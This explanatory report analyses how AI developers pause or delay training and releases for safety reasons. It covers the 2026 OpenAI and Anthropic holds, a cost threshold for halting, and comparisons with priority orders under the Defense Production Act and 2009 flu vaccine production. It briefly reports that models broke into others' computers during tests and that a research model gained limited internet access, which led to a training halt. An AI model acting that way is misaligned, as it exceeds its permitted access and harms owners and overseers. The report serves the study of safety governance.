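# Overriding committed training and release schedules when a safety need arises

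## What counts as overriding a committed schedule?

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the rewards it earns. The company first wanted tighter safety and security requirements for the run's computing environment. The run went ahead on 28 August with those requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

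A committed schedule is a plan for production, training or release to which an organisation has already tied money, machines, staff or public promises. Overriding it means deliberately departing from it. Organisations make such plans because they have to book scarce resources early, so overriding one means giving up something already bought or promised. An AI developer's plan depends on compute, the processor time used to train, test and run its models. In 2026, the urgent need that disrupted such plans was mostly a safety concern, either that models had broken into other people's computers during tests or that thieves might steal the models.

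Overrides are often partial. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products while its largest run was paused. Judging an override therefore requires knowing which part of the schedule changed and what resources the developer had already put into that part.

### From chips to customers

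The commitments begin with compute contracts, signed long before a model exists. The Indian Express explained in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* that a developer must book much of its capacity years ahead, without knowing how much its customers will use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. In *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Mint put the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030. Some of the wider arrangements are conditional, but Reuters, working from an earlier draft of the prospectus, reported that Anthropic would owe about 80% of at least $518 billion whether or not it used the capacity. IBTimes UK repeated that figure in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.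 The 80% share may not hold for the later, larger total.

The developer can still cheaply change what its chips are used for. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and has more customer demand than machines, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If a training run does not start, its processors can serve customers or run safety experiments instead. It is harder to know how smoothly this works, since Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute among workloads.

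Next is pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. It produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model operates. Anthropic told investors that training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The developer can delay the start without losing the work of preparing data and setting aside machines. Once the run is going, engineers save checkpoints, copies of the model at one point in its training, from which they can resume after a stop, but changing the network's design may mean starting again. If the worry is theft, waiting until the run is over has a further drawback, because by then the developer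 has to guard the new weights.

In reinforcement learning the commitment is easier to divide. A run draws on many RL environments, each a task packaged with its tools and scoring rule, so the developer can remove the doubtful ones and continue with the rest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company did roughly this in the summer of 2026, when it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, then resumed most RL while some environments waited for manual review. If the model has already learned something bad, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint and lose only the training done since. But containment matters during training too, because a model that runs code and uses tools can do damage before release, so the developer cannot put off every security question until launch.

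Evaluation, which tests what a model can do and whether it stays within its limits, ties up less machinery but more people, some of them outside the company. Outside testers have their own schedules, and the release date depends on their results. A developer can stop a test quickly, but it then stops learning about the model, and it may need that knowledge to decide whether work can resume. For this reason, OpenAI kept smaller evaluations going during its hold to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

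A developer's own staff use a model before customers see it. This internal use is already inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs or actions, and other teams soon come to depend on it. According to Anthropic's figure, reported by Mint, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Taking a new model away from staff still causes fairly little disruption if they can go back to its predecessor. In November, Anthropic limited internal use of one model while it continued testing, Sambad English reported in *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

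In a limited release, the developer also makes promises to chosen partners. Because the group is small, the developer can narrow access or change the filters without disrupting the public. OpenAI planned to give a few testers access to the advanced cybersecurity functions of Astra, the model it was preparing that August, and then extend access to a wider group of defenders.

Changes become expensive after general release because customers have built products on the model and the company has announced it publicly. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about "the need to withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". A developer can still restore an earlier version if it runs the model on its own machines, but it cannot recall published weights.

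These stages overlap because a developer works on several models at once. The RL runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra, while other teams prepared the current version for launch. When Anthropic later put off pretraining its next model, its existing models stayed on sale, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. A hold at an early stage may not affect customers for many months, and may hardly affect them at all if the later stages have slack.

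### What the urgent work competes for

Safety work and scheduled work draw on the same scarce resources: compute, specialist staff, secure test environments and calendar time. More of one resource does not readily make up for a lack of another.

The extra compute is the easiest burden to quantify. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring, in which automated systems watch a model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, used about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. A team that has to fit this monitoring into a fixed compute allowance can run about a sixth less inference (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). OpenAI added that the overhead varies a good deal between workloads, so this is only a rough guide.

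Finding staff for safety work is harder than a large company's headcount suggests. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the technical employees Anthropic first moved to safety projects in the autumn came mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams. This is probably because the people who know a training system well enough to secure it are largely the people who would otherwise be using it.

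A halt frees up secure environments less than any other resource. In August, a significant number of OpenAI's Astra workloads could not resume until engineers had moved them to better-isolated systems. OpenAI put safety and alignment work (alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend) first in the queue, but some of the safety research still had to wait for a secure environment.

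A company cannot recover lost calendar time by spending more money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay substantial. He estimated that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and if that gap is three months, six weeks is about half of it. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at generally six to twelve months.

### The forms an override can take

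Companies and newspapers call almost any interruption a pause, but it is useful to distinguish a halt, which stops work under way, from a hold, which keeps planned work from starting. A hold mainly causes delay, while a halt also requires the work of stopping safely and resuming. When Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed the pretraining of a new model, NDTV ran the headline *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, although on the company's own wording this was a hold. OpenAI has also described its large RL run inconsistently. On 18 August it called the run "planned" and "on hold", and two weeks later it wrote of having "restarted" it. The earlier description, written while the run was still waiting, suggests a hold.

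OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a clearer case. The company stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

| Form | What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stops work under way, with the option of restarting it | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times reported |
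| Hold | Does not start a planned run, or make a planned release, until a condition is met | Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027, as Rojas reported |
| Rollback | Returns a model in training to an earlier checkpoint, or a product to an earlier version | Anthropic went back three days in an RL run in February 2026 |
| Restricted release | Gives a model to fewer people, or with fewer functions, than in a full launch | OpenAI reserved Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group at first |
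| Withdrawal | Takes a released model or function away from its users | Anthropic named this to investors as a risk, in the line that The New Republic quoted |
| Cancellation | Drops a planned run or release for good | Hypothetical: a developer abandons a model and gives its compute to other projects |
| Reassignment | Moves staff or compute from planned work to the urgent need | Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in spring 2026 |

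One decision often combines several of these forms. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement combined a hold on pretraining with a reassignment of staff, and the company also delayed the general release of some advanced models. Every form except cancellation also raises the question of how it ends. The conditions that a team or system must meet before normal work resumes are usually called exit criteria.

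### Slips, gates and industry-wide pauses

Schedules also slip for reasons unrelated to safety, such as late chips or a training run that behaves oddly and takes engineers two weeks to diagnose. A missed date is therefore not enough to show that a schedule was overridden. A better test is whether the work could have gone ahead on time and someone with the authority to let it proceed decided against it because of a safety concern.

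A company can override a committed schedule for safety reasons even if no incident has occurred. Amodei said that Anthropic's November hold was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred, and that the company would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). On that account, the hold was a safety override. But outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the machines and data would have been ready in November anyway, and a company running late for ordinary reasons has some motive to cite safety instead.

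A planned safety gate is a check already in the schedule. OpenAI's gates come from its Preparedness Framework, which ties required safeguards to dangerous levels of capability, such as High and Critical. Anthropic's counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), covers the safeguards and risk reports that the company requires as its models grow more capable. A developer that allows three weeks for a test, passes it and releases on the planned date has kept to its schedule, however demanding the test. It overrides the schedule when the test result changes the date of the release or other work that depended on the test.

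Astra's case involved both a planned threshold and a delay that, as far as one can tell, was not planned. OpenAI's framework already had a Critical level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human intervention. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might be that capable. It then required more monitoring and delayed parts of the model's development and release.

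An override can stop counting as one if it becomes a standing rule. Anthropic intends to try a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models that advance its capabilities to help build their successors. The first wait would interrupt established practice, but if the company keeps the rule, later schedules will include the two weeks.

An industry-wide pause differs from a single company's pause in who has to agree to it. AI companies use the word "pacing" for any slowing of development that lets safety work keep up, and Anthropic distinguishes two kinds. Pacing within a company is a series of decisions to put safety before speed when they conflict, while pacing across the field needs verifiable coordination between governments and companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI capabilities in general to improve more slowly. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier,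 Part 2* (2026), presents proposals for legislation alongside steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. Anthropic can try a 14-day waiting period on its own authority, whereas Amodei proposed an initial 60 to 90 days for the industry. A company that waits alone must expect its rivals to keep working, but it would lose much less ground if a rule bound all of them and they all obeyed it.

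## When is an interruption worth its cost?

### Which costs count

Suppose an AI developer has spent $400 million on a training run, needs another $50 million to finish it, and then learns of a possible security flaw. The $400 million is a sunk cost. No decision can recover it, so it is not a reason to finish the run or to stop. Being close to the end can still be a good reason to continue, because another $50 million buys a complete model. That reason depends on the remaining cost and the model's value, so it would be just as strong if the first part of the run had cost $40 million. Experiments have found that people often let past spending influence them anyway.

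A cost that the developer has committed to but not yet paid is easier to misjudge, because the developer still has the money. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, and will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's prospectus. The initial binding periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would have owed the same fee if it had left those machines idle for two weeks in November 2026, so the fee should not affect a decision about a November halt. The fee becomes relevant when deciding whether to keep the machines beyond the middle of 2027, because Anthropic could have given notice by then.

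The remaining costs are avoidable, meaning that the developer bears them only if it halts. Some are direct payments, such as compensation to a partner for a missed date. The largest is usually an opportunity cost, the value of the work that the machines and staff would otherwise have done. If a company's leased processors sit idle for two weeks, its accounts may show no extra spending, but it has still lost two weeks of training. If the processors serve customers during that time, the company loses only the difference in value between the two uses.

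### The threshold for halting

Four quantities are enough for a basic test. Let p be the chance that the concern is real, d the chance that halting leads to the problem being found and fixed, L the harm if the problem goes unfixed, and C the full cost of halting, including idle machines, delayed revenue and the work of restarting.

If the developer carries on, the expected harm is p × L. If it halts, it pays C for certain, and it still suffers the harm when the problem is real and the halt fails to fix it, so its expected loss is C + p × (1 − d) × L. Halting is cheaper when

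p × d × L > C,

which puts the threshold probability at

p* = C / (d × L).

Suppose, hypothetically, that a halt would cost $100 million (C), the harm if the safety concern is real would be $5 billion (L), and halting would reduce that expected harm by 60% (d = 0.6). The halt is then worth its cost if the chance that the concern is real exceeds $100 million ÷ $3 billion, or about 3.3%. A manager who sees a 5% chance should halt, because halting would cost $100 million and reduce expected harm by $150 million. That decision is right even though the concern will prove unfounded in 19 out of 20 such cases.

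Now suppose the company bears only a tenth of the harm and the rest falls on others, such as people whose computers its model breaks into. Its own L is $500 million, and its threshold rises to about 33%. At any probability between 3.3% and 33%, the company saves money by carrying on, but society as a whole would be better off if it stopped. At 10%, for instance, a halt prevents $300 million of expected harm, but the company would have borne only $30 million of that, and it pays the full $100 million cost of halting. Legal liability narrows the gap by making the company bear more of the harm. Competition probably widens it, because customers who leave for a rival during a delay are a loss to the company but mostly a transfer for society. Delay can also hurt outsiders, such as security teams waiting for a better tool, and a complete social calculation would include that harm.

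The value of d needs as much justification as the other three. If a company stops work without a plan for finding the fault, d might be 0.1, which raises the threshold to 20%. If C is larger than d × L, the halt is not justified even if the concern is certain to be real.

The same reasoning helps decide how long a halt should last. At $100 million for two weeks, each day costs about $7.1 million. If p is 10%, one more day is worth paying for if it raises d by at least 1.4 percentage points. Each of the first few days of an investigation will often raise d by much more than that. By the fifth week, when engineers are repeating checks they have already run, a gain that large may be much less likely.

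### What two idle weeks cost

One part of C, the cost of idle machines, can be estimated separately using rental prices. The developer may owe the same lease payments whether or not it interrupts the work, but market rent is a fair measure of what the machine time is worth in another use.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes a large cluster with over 220,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training. A two-week interruption (336 hours) on a cluster of that size loses about 74 million GPU-hours.

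The price of a GPU-hour depends heavily on the chip and the contract. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a weighted average across many providers of $2.80 in March 2026 for the Nvidia H100, an older chip still in wide use. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median list price of $5.45 in November for the newest chips, though the group includes a consumer graphics card that probably lowers the median. At the top of the range, the cloud company Nebius has charged $8.50 since 1 October for Nvidia's newer B200, rented without a long commitment, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

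| Rental price | Per GPU-hour | 100,000 GPUs idle for two weeks | 220,000 GPUs idle for two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 average (SemiAnalysis) | $2.80 | $94 million | $207 million |
| Newest chips, median list price (Sarı) | $5.45 | $183 million | $403 million |
| B200 without commitment (Asianet Newsable) | $8.50 | $286 million | $628 million |

A whole-cluster contract gives a rough check. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026) in May, Anthropic's fee was then $1.25 billion a month, or about $575 million for two weeks. That fee also covered capacity in a second data centre, Colossus II, so it cannot just be divided by 220,000. Large customers on long contracts also tend to pay less than list price. Leaving a cluster of this size entirely idle for two weeks seems likely to cost a few hundred million dollars.

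If the interruption cost $400 million, the threshold in the worked example would be 13% rather than 3.3%. But if the developer can switch the machines to work worth three-quarters as much as the halted run, the net loss falls back to $100 million. SemiAnalysis listed H100 capacity without a long commitment as sold out from February to April 2026. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, though an extra hour of compute would not necessarily earn that average return.

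Delaying a model also postpones the revenue from it. Anthropic's sales ran at about $46 billion a year in that quarter. If a new model would raise them by a tenth, a two-week delay would put off roughly $177 million of sales, some of which the company would make later anyway.

### When the act cannot be undone

When a decision can't be reversed, waiting can be valuable because it leaves time to learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out this value for land that a government could develop now, develop later or preserve. The government can't undo development, but if it waits, it may learn how valuable the untouched land is before deciding.

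Call the future benefit of going ahead G and the future benefit of holding back H, both uncertain today. A decision-maker who has to settle the matter now can only pick whichever looks better on average. One who learns first can pick the better of the two in every case. The difference is the option value of waiting:

E[max(G, H)] − max(E[G], E[H]),

where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. It can never be negative, because the freedom to choose after learning cannot make the choice worse.

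Dixit and Pindyck reached a similar result for business investment in a 1994 book. In their simplest case, a firm can build a factory today, or wait one period to see whether its product's price rises or falls and build only if the factory will be profitable. Building today may be profitable on average and still be worse than waiting. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that this option value has the same mathematical form as the environmental one. In both, waiting is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

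Releasing a model with open weights, which anyone can download and keep, comes close to Arrow and Fisher's case. (OpenAI delayed such a release in 2025 for more safety tests.) Suppose that publication is worth $100 million if the model is safe and does $1 billion of harm if it is not, and that there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe. Publishing now is worth 0.95 × $100 million − 0.05 × $1 billion = $45 million on average, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. Now suppose that two months of testing would show for certain whether the model is safe, and that the delay would cost $10 million. The developer would publish only a safe model, so its expected gain would be $95 million − $10 million = $85 million, which is $40 million more than it would get by publishing now.

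If the developer keeps the weights, it can still withdraw the model, and the harm before withdrawal might be $50 million instead of $1 billion. Immediate release is then worth $92.5 million, slightly more than waiting.

The OECD lists the conditions under which this reasoning applies: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The last is easy to neglect. A developer that delays a release by two months but runs no new tests loses that time and gains little or nothing.

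Irreversibility does not decide the question by itself, either. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), a reply to critics of the idea, quotes Arrow and Fisher's remark that an irreversible act may still be the right one, because the loss of flexibility has to be weighed against the other costs and benefits. It also warns against adding option value as a separate benefit at the end of a sound analysis. In the open-weight example, the gain from learning, before subtracting the cost of the delay, is 0.05 × $1 billion, or $50 million. This is p × d × L with a test that never misses (d = 1). Adding a premium for irreversibility would count that gain twice.

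A harder objection is that sometimes the only way to learn is to go ahead. An oil company finds out whether there is oil under the seabed by drilling, so the prospect of learning is a reason to do at least some drilling. Fisher and Hanemann replied that uncertainty about environmental damage is different, because separate research can usually reduce it while the land stays as it is. They also asked how much drilling the company needs, since a few exploratory wells may be enough. AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. Testers can measure a model's ability to attack computer systems without releasing it, but it is hard to know how millions of people will use it until some of them have it. A limited release on the developer's own machines serves the same purpose as an exploratory well, because the developer can still end it.

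A developer can also run a short check before deciding on a long halt. In the earlier example of a halt that costs $100 million, with a threshold of 3.3%, a full halt does not pay if p is only 2%. But a two-day check might cost $10 million, detect a real problem 90% of the time and raise a false alarm in 10% of sound cases. An alarm would raise the probability of a real problem to about 15.5%, well over the threshold, and the developer would halt. Without an alarm, the probability would fall to about 0.2% and work would continue. On average, the check and the halts that follow from it would yield a net gain of about $32 million. The same check is not worth running when p is already 50%, because even a clean result leaves a 10% chance of a real problem, which is still above the threshold, so the developer should halt whatever the check finds.

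Halting can also have effects that are hard to reverse, such as losing a partner. The value of keeping options open is then a reason to continue the work, or at least to pause it in a way that keeps the partner.

### Why a full schedule makes urgent work wait

Managers have a strong reason to keep expensive machines busy all the time, but a full schedule leaves no room for urgent work when it comes up.

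Queueing theory has a simple model of this, called M/M/1. One machine handles one job at a time. Jobs arrive at random, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short jobs are common and a few are very long. Suppose the average job takes a week and the machine is busy 95% of the time. In the long run, a new job finds an average of 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 19 jobs ahead of it, counting the one in progress. If it waits its turn, it waits an average of 19 weeks.

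Suppose the new job is a safety evaluation, and management moves it to the head of the queue without interrupting the job in progress. The machine has a 95% chance of being busy, and because job lengths are exponentially distributed, a job in progress has on average another week to run, however long it has already been running. The evaluation therefore waits 0.95 weeks on average. If management lets it interrupt the job in progress, it starts at once.

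| Machine busy | Wait in turn | Wait with priority, no interruption | Wait with the right to interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 week | 0.5 weeks | None |
| 80% | 4 weeks | 0.8 weeks | None |
| 95% | 19 weeks | 0.95 weeks | None |
| 99% | 99 weeks | 0.99 weeks | None |

The step from 80% to 95% buys less than a fifth more output and makes the ordinary wait almost five times as long.

Real clusters differ from this model. Managers plan most jobs in advance, engineers can split a cluster among many jobs at once, and managers would drop some routine jobs before the queue grew to 19 weeks. Less randomness also shortens waits. If every job took exactly a week, the wait would be 9.5 weeks in turn and just under half a week with priority. The model also assumes urgent jobs are so rare that they never queue behind one another. But priority shortens the wait far more than any of these refinements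 does, which should also be true of real clusters.

Interrupting a training run also costs money, because engineers lose the work done since the last checkpoint. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at $2.80 an hour each, every lost hour costs $280,000. If engineers save a checkpoint every four hours, they lose two hours of work on average, and if reloading and checking take another two, the interruption costs about $1.1 million. That is a small loss compared with delaying the investigation of a possible break-in by a week. Without checkpoints, an interruption could destroy weeks of work, and it might be better to let the job finish.

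Frequent interruptions can cause long delays. Suppose urgent jobs, also averaging a week, take up 2% of the machine's time on top of the existing 95%. The average time from an ordinary job's arrival to its completion rises from 20 weeks to 34, even if restarting interrupted jobs takes no extra time. A company that expects a steady flow of urgent safety work would do better to plan spare capacity for it.

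### The case for leaving the plan alone

When a factory changes its final schedule too often, small changes cause much larger ones at earlier stages of production. Planners have long called this schedule nervousness. If a bus maker swaps two orders on its assembly line, it needs different seats and axles, and its suppliers have to rearrange their own work, though some have already cut the metal. If the bus maker then swaps the orders back, it may end up with the wrong parts for both.

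The usual remedy is a frozen period. Planners fix the schedule for the next few weeks, often for about as long as suppliers need to deliver, and take new requests only for later dates. A longer freeze gives everyone more certainty, but the factory has to hold more stock or turn down late orders.

An AI developer's teams depend on one another in much the same way. One team prepares the data for a run while another books outside testers for the week after it should end. Postponing the run disrupts both, and the cost of that disruption belongs in C. If it adds $30 million to the $100 million in the worked example, the threshold rises from 3.3% to 4.3%. This is a valid but limited argument for stability. A freeze is meant to stop managers from reshuffling the plan for small gains, and it works best when everyone knows beforehand what kind of emergency can override it.

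False alarms are a more serious worry. When the probability of a problem is right at the 3.3% threshold, 29 out of every 30 halts are false alarms. The 30 halts cost $3 billion and the one that was needed prevents $3 billion of expected harm, so they break even, but only if the thirtieth halt is as effective as the first. If staff come to treat halts as drills and investigate less carefully, d could fall from 0.6 to 0.3, which would double the threshold to 6.7%. Engineers may also keep a doubt to themselves if reporting it stops a thousand colleagues from working.

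Raising the threshold for everything would mean missing more real problems, and on the same figures missing one is thirty times as bad as a false alarm. It is usually better to make each response smaller. A developer that can suspend one suspicious RL environment and leave the rest running has a much lower C, so it can tolerate more false alarms.

### When nobody knows the odds

The test requires estimates of p and L, and for a new kind of AI failure there may be little basis for either. Suppose that reasonable people put p anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and L anywhere from $500 million to $50 billion. With d at 0.6, the expected benefit of a halt ranges from $300,000 to $3 billion. A halt costing $100 million could therefore pass or fail the test, depending on which estimates the decision-maker chooses.

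Using the most likely harm as the estimate of L can make it far too low. If there is a 90% chance that the harm would be $1 billion and a 10% chance that it would be $100 billion, the average is $10.9 billion, about eleven times the most likely figure, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely case. Multiplying an average p by an average L also understates the expected harm if the problems most likely to be real are also the worst ones. When the harm includes deaths, putting it in dollars requires a moral judgement that the company has no special right to make for other people.

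One response is to choose the option with the smaller worst-case regret. If the developer halts and there is no problem, it regrets the $100 million the halt cost. If it carries on and the problem is real, it regrets $2.9 billion, which is the $3 billion of expected harm a halt would have prevented minus the $100 million saved by not halting. Minimising the worst regret therefore means halting. But the rule doesn't depend on p, the probability that the problem is real, so a company that followed it strictly would halt however weak the evidence was, even over a rumour.

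The test is more useful when run backwards. The developer usually knows C fairly well and can form some view of d, so it can work out p* for a range of possible harms and then ask its engineers whether they are confident that the true probability is lower. It is easier to judge whether a probability is under 3% than to estimate it, and if nobody can defend the claim that it is, the developer has a reason to halt or at least to run a quick check. Shorter halts make the decision easier because they cost less. Two days at $7.1 million a day cost about $14 million. If those two days have a 20% chance of finding and fixing a $5 billion problem that exists, they pay for themselves whenever the probability of the problem is above 1.4%.

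## How do other industries move scarce capacity to an urgent need?

An urgent job on a nearly full machine starts within about a week if it has priority, but may wait for months if it does not. Someone still has to decide which jobs deserve priority and whose work waits. In the United States, federal officials have the legal authority to decide this for government orders. Flu vaccine makers in 2009 mostly finished one job before starting the next. Microsoft's chairman set the priority in a 2002 memo, and Google's engineers use a number they agree on in advance.

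### Priority orders and the Tepezza shortage

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US law, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work when he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. Presidents have interpreted "national defence" broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Biden administration also used it to invest in clean energy.

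Officials exercise the power by putting a priority rating on an order. *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules sets out two ratings, DO and DX. A DO order takes precedence over unrated orders, and a DX order takes precedence over DO and unrated orders. Orders with the same rating rank equally.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016) generally requires a supplier to accept a rated order for an item it normally sells. The supplier cannot refuse just because it has promised the capacity to an unrated customer. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. It must also pass the rating on when it buys parts or materials for the job, so the priority extends down the supply chain.

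The supplier has to reschedule only as much as the delivery date requires. Suppose a factory accepts a DO order due on 3 June and can meet that date only by delaying an unrated order. The unrated order has to wait, even if it is already half finished. If a DX order due on 15 July then arrives and the factory can meet both dates, the DO order keeps its place in the schedule. The Commerce Department's regulation gives much the same example, with a date corrected by *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024).

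In 2020, officials used these powers for Operation Warp Speed, the government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. They told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that by December they had put ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. A lawyer for the programme told DVIDS, the US military's news service, that officials approved a rating only once they understood its knock-on effects on other customers.

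One of those customers was Horizon Therapeutics. It sold Tepezza, the only drug US regulators had approved for thyroid eye disease, a rare condition that can damage sight. Horizon relied on a contractor, Catalent, to put the drug into vials, and had booked capacity at Catalent's plant in Bloomington, Indiana, according to Fierce Pharma's *Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped for Warp Speed*. In December 2020 Operation Warp Speed ordered Catalent to prioritize certain vaccine work. Catalent then cancelled production slots that Horizon described as guaranteed and contracted. S&P Global (2021) identified the vaccine as Moderna's.

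Horizon had so little spare stock that it expected to run short within weeks. Its Tepezza sales fell from $344 million in the last quarter of 2020 (S&P Global) to $2.1 million in the first quarter of 2021, and the $2.1 million was an accounting adjustment to the previous year's sales (Horizon Therapeutics, 2021). The interruption therefore cost the company around $340 million in sales that quarter, though it may have made some of those sales later. The DPA protects a supplier from damages claims when it breaks a contract to comply with a rated order, so Horizon had little prospect of recovering the loss from Catalent.

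CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*, a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, estimated that about 2,000 patients might have gone without the drug for more than four months. A course is eight doses, three weeks apart. One patient had received six when the shortage began, and by the end of March her vision was blurring again and she had stopped driving on freeways. Horizon also put off three clinical studies, one of which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required.

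Horizon resumed production without waiting for the vaccine orders to end. It brought forward a planned switch to larger batches of Tepezza, which would yield more vials from each slot. The FDA approved the larger batches on 30 March 2021, and supply resumed in April. The FDA approved a second manufacturer in December, according to Horizon Therapeutics' *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Government officials could also end an order's priority by removing its rating. They later removed the rating from three companies' vaccine orders and kept it for others, according to FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines*.

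The vaccine order was probably justified, given how many people COVID-19 was killing that winter. Terry Smith, one of Tepezza's developers, told CIDRAP that he understood the decision. But the displaced customers had no say in it, and an official who understands the second-order effects of a rating does not have to bear them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Invoking Defense Production Act for COVID-19 vaccines causing shortages of some drugs* reported a case similar to Horizon's, in which Pfizer warned hospitals that its vaccine production might cause short-term shortages of some of its other drugs, including an antibiotic.

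A standing power can also lapse. Most of the DPA's authorities expired on 30 September 2025, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a note for government contractors by the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress later renewed them to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap funding law signed that month extended them again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). A bill before Congress would allow priority orders only after a declared emergency or natural disaster.

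### Flu vaccine in 2009

American laboratories identified a new H1N1 influenza virus in mid-April 2009, when manufacturers were already producing seasonal vaccine for the following winter. A vaccine against the new virus needed the same factories and fertilised chicken eggs, in which the virus grows. Egg-based production can take six months or more, according to *Mitigating the Impact of Pandemic Influenza through Vaccine Innovation*, a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

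The manufacturers could abandon the seasonal vaccine and prepare for the new strain, or finish the seasonal batch first. In mid-May, advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) saw no reason yet to stop seasonal production. Most manufacturers finished the bulk of their seasonal vaccine before switching to the new strain. About 114 million seasonal doses reached American clinics and pharmacies.

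Finishing was more reasonable than it may look. Companies received the seed virus, which they grow in eggs to make the vaccine, only around the end of May, so a factory that had cleared its lines in April would have had nothing to grow for about a month. Seasonal flu also kills thousands of Americans in most winters, and in May nobody knew how deadly the new virus would be.

Congress quickly funded the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* records that a law signed on 26 June released $1.9 billion at once and up to $5.8 billion more on the president's request. The FDA licensed the first pandemic vaccines on 15 September, and clinics gave the first doses on 5 October. The government had aimed for 120 million doses by the end of October. Infections peaked late that month. On 18 November, states could still order only 49.9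 million doses, or 42% of the goal, The Washington Times (2009) reported.

Low yields probably contributed more to the shortfall than the decision to finish the seasonal vaccine did. The president of one manufacturer, CSL Biotherapies, told lawmakers that the June seed virus produced between a third and a half of the vaccine that the company had expected. At that yield, a factory that planned to make 3 million doses a week would make 1 million to 1.5 million, and would need 20 to 30 weeks instead of 10 to make 30 million doses. A company that dropped its seasonal work as soon as the seed virus arrived would have gained a few weeks at most. Manufacturers had an obvious interest in blaming the virus, but GAO's *Influenza Vaccine* (2011) also linked the production delays to egg-based technology.

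The low yield also reduced the value of switching. A week of factory time on the pandemic strain produced fewer doses than planned, so each pandemic dose displaced two or three times as much other production as expected. Nobody could have known this in May, but a company could have learned it sooner by growing a small trial batch while seasonal production continued, just as a developer can run a short check before a long halt.

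People waiting for the pandemic vaccine bore most of the delay, while taxpayers bore most of the financial risk because the government had ordered the doses. Tens of millions of doses expired unused. The response had over $6 billion available, most of which went to vaccines and grants to states and cities, according to GAO's *Responding to Infectious Diseases* (2014). GAO also concluded that spending before 2009 had helped by preparing manufacturers to make more vaccine when it was needed.

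In February 2010 the WHO recommended including the pandemic strain in the next seasonal vaccine. The factories then went back to their usual yearly schedule, without anyone having to declare that the switch to pandemic production had ended.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

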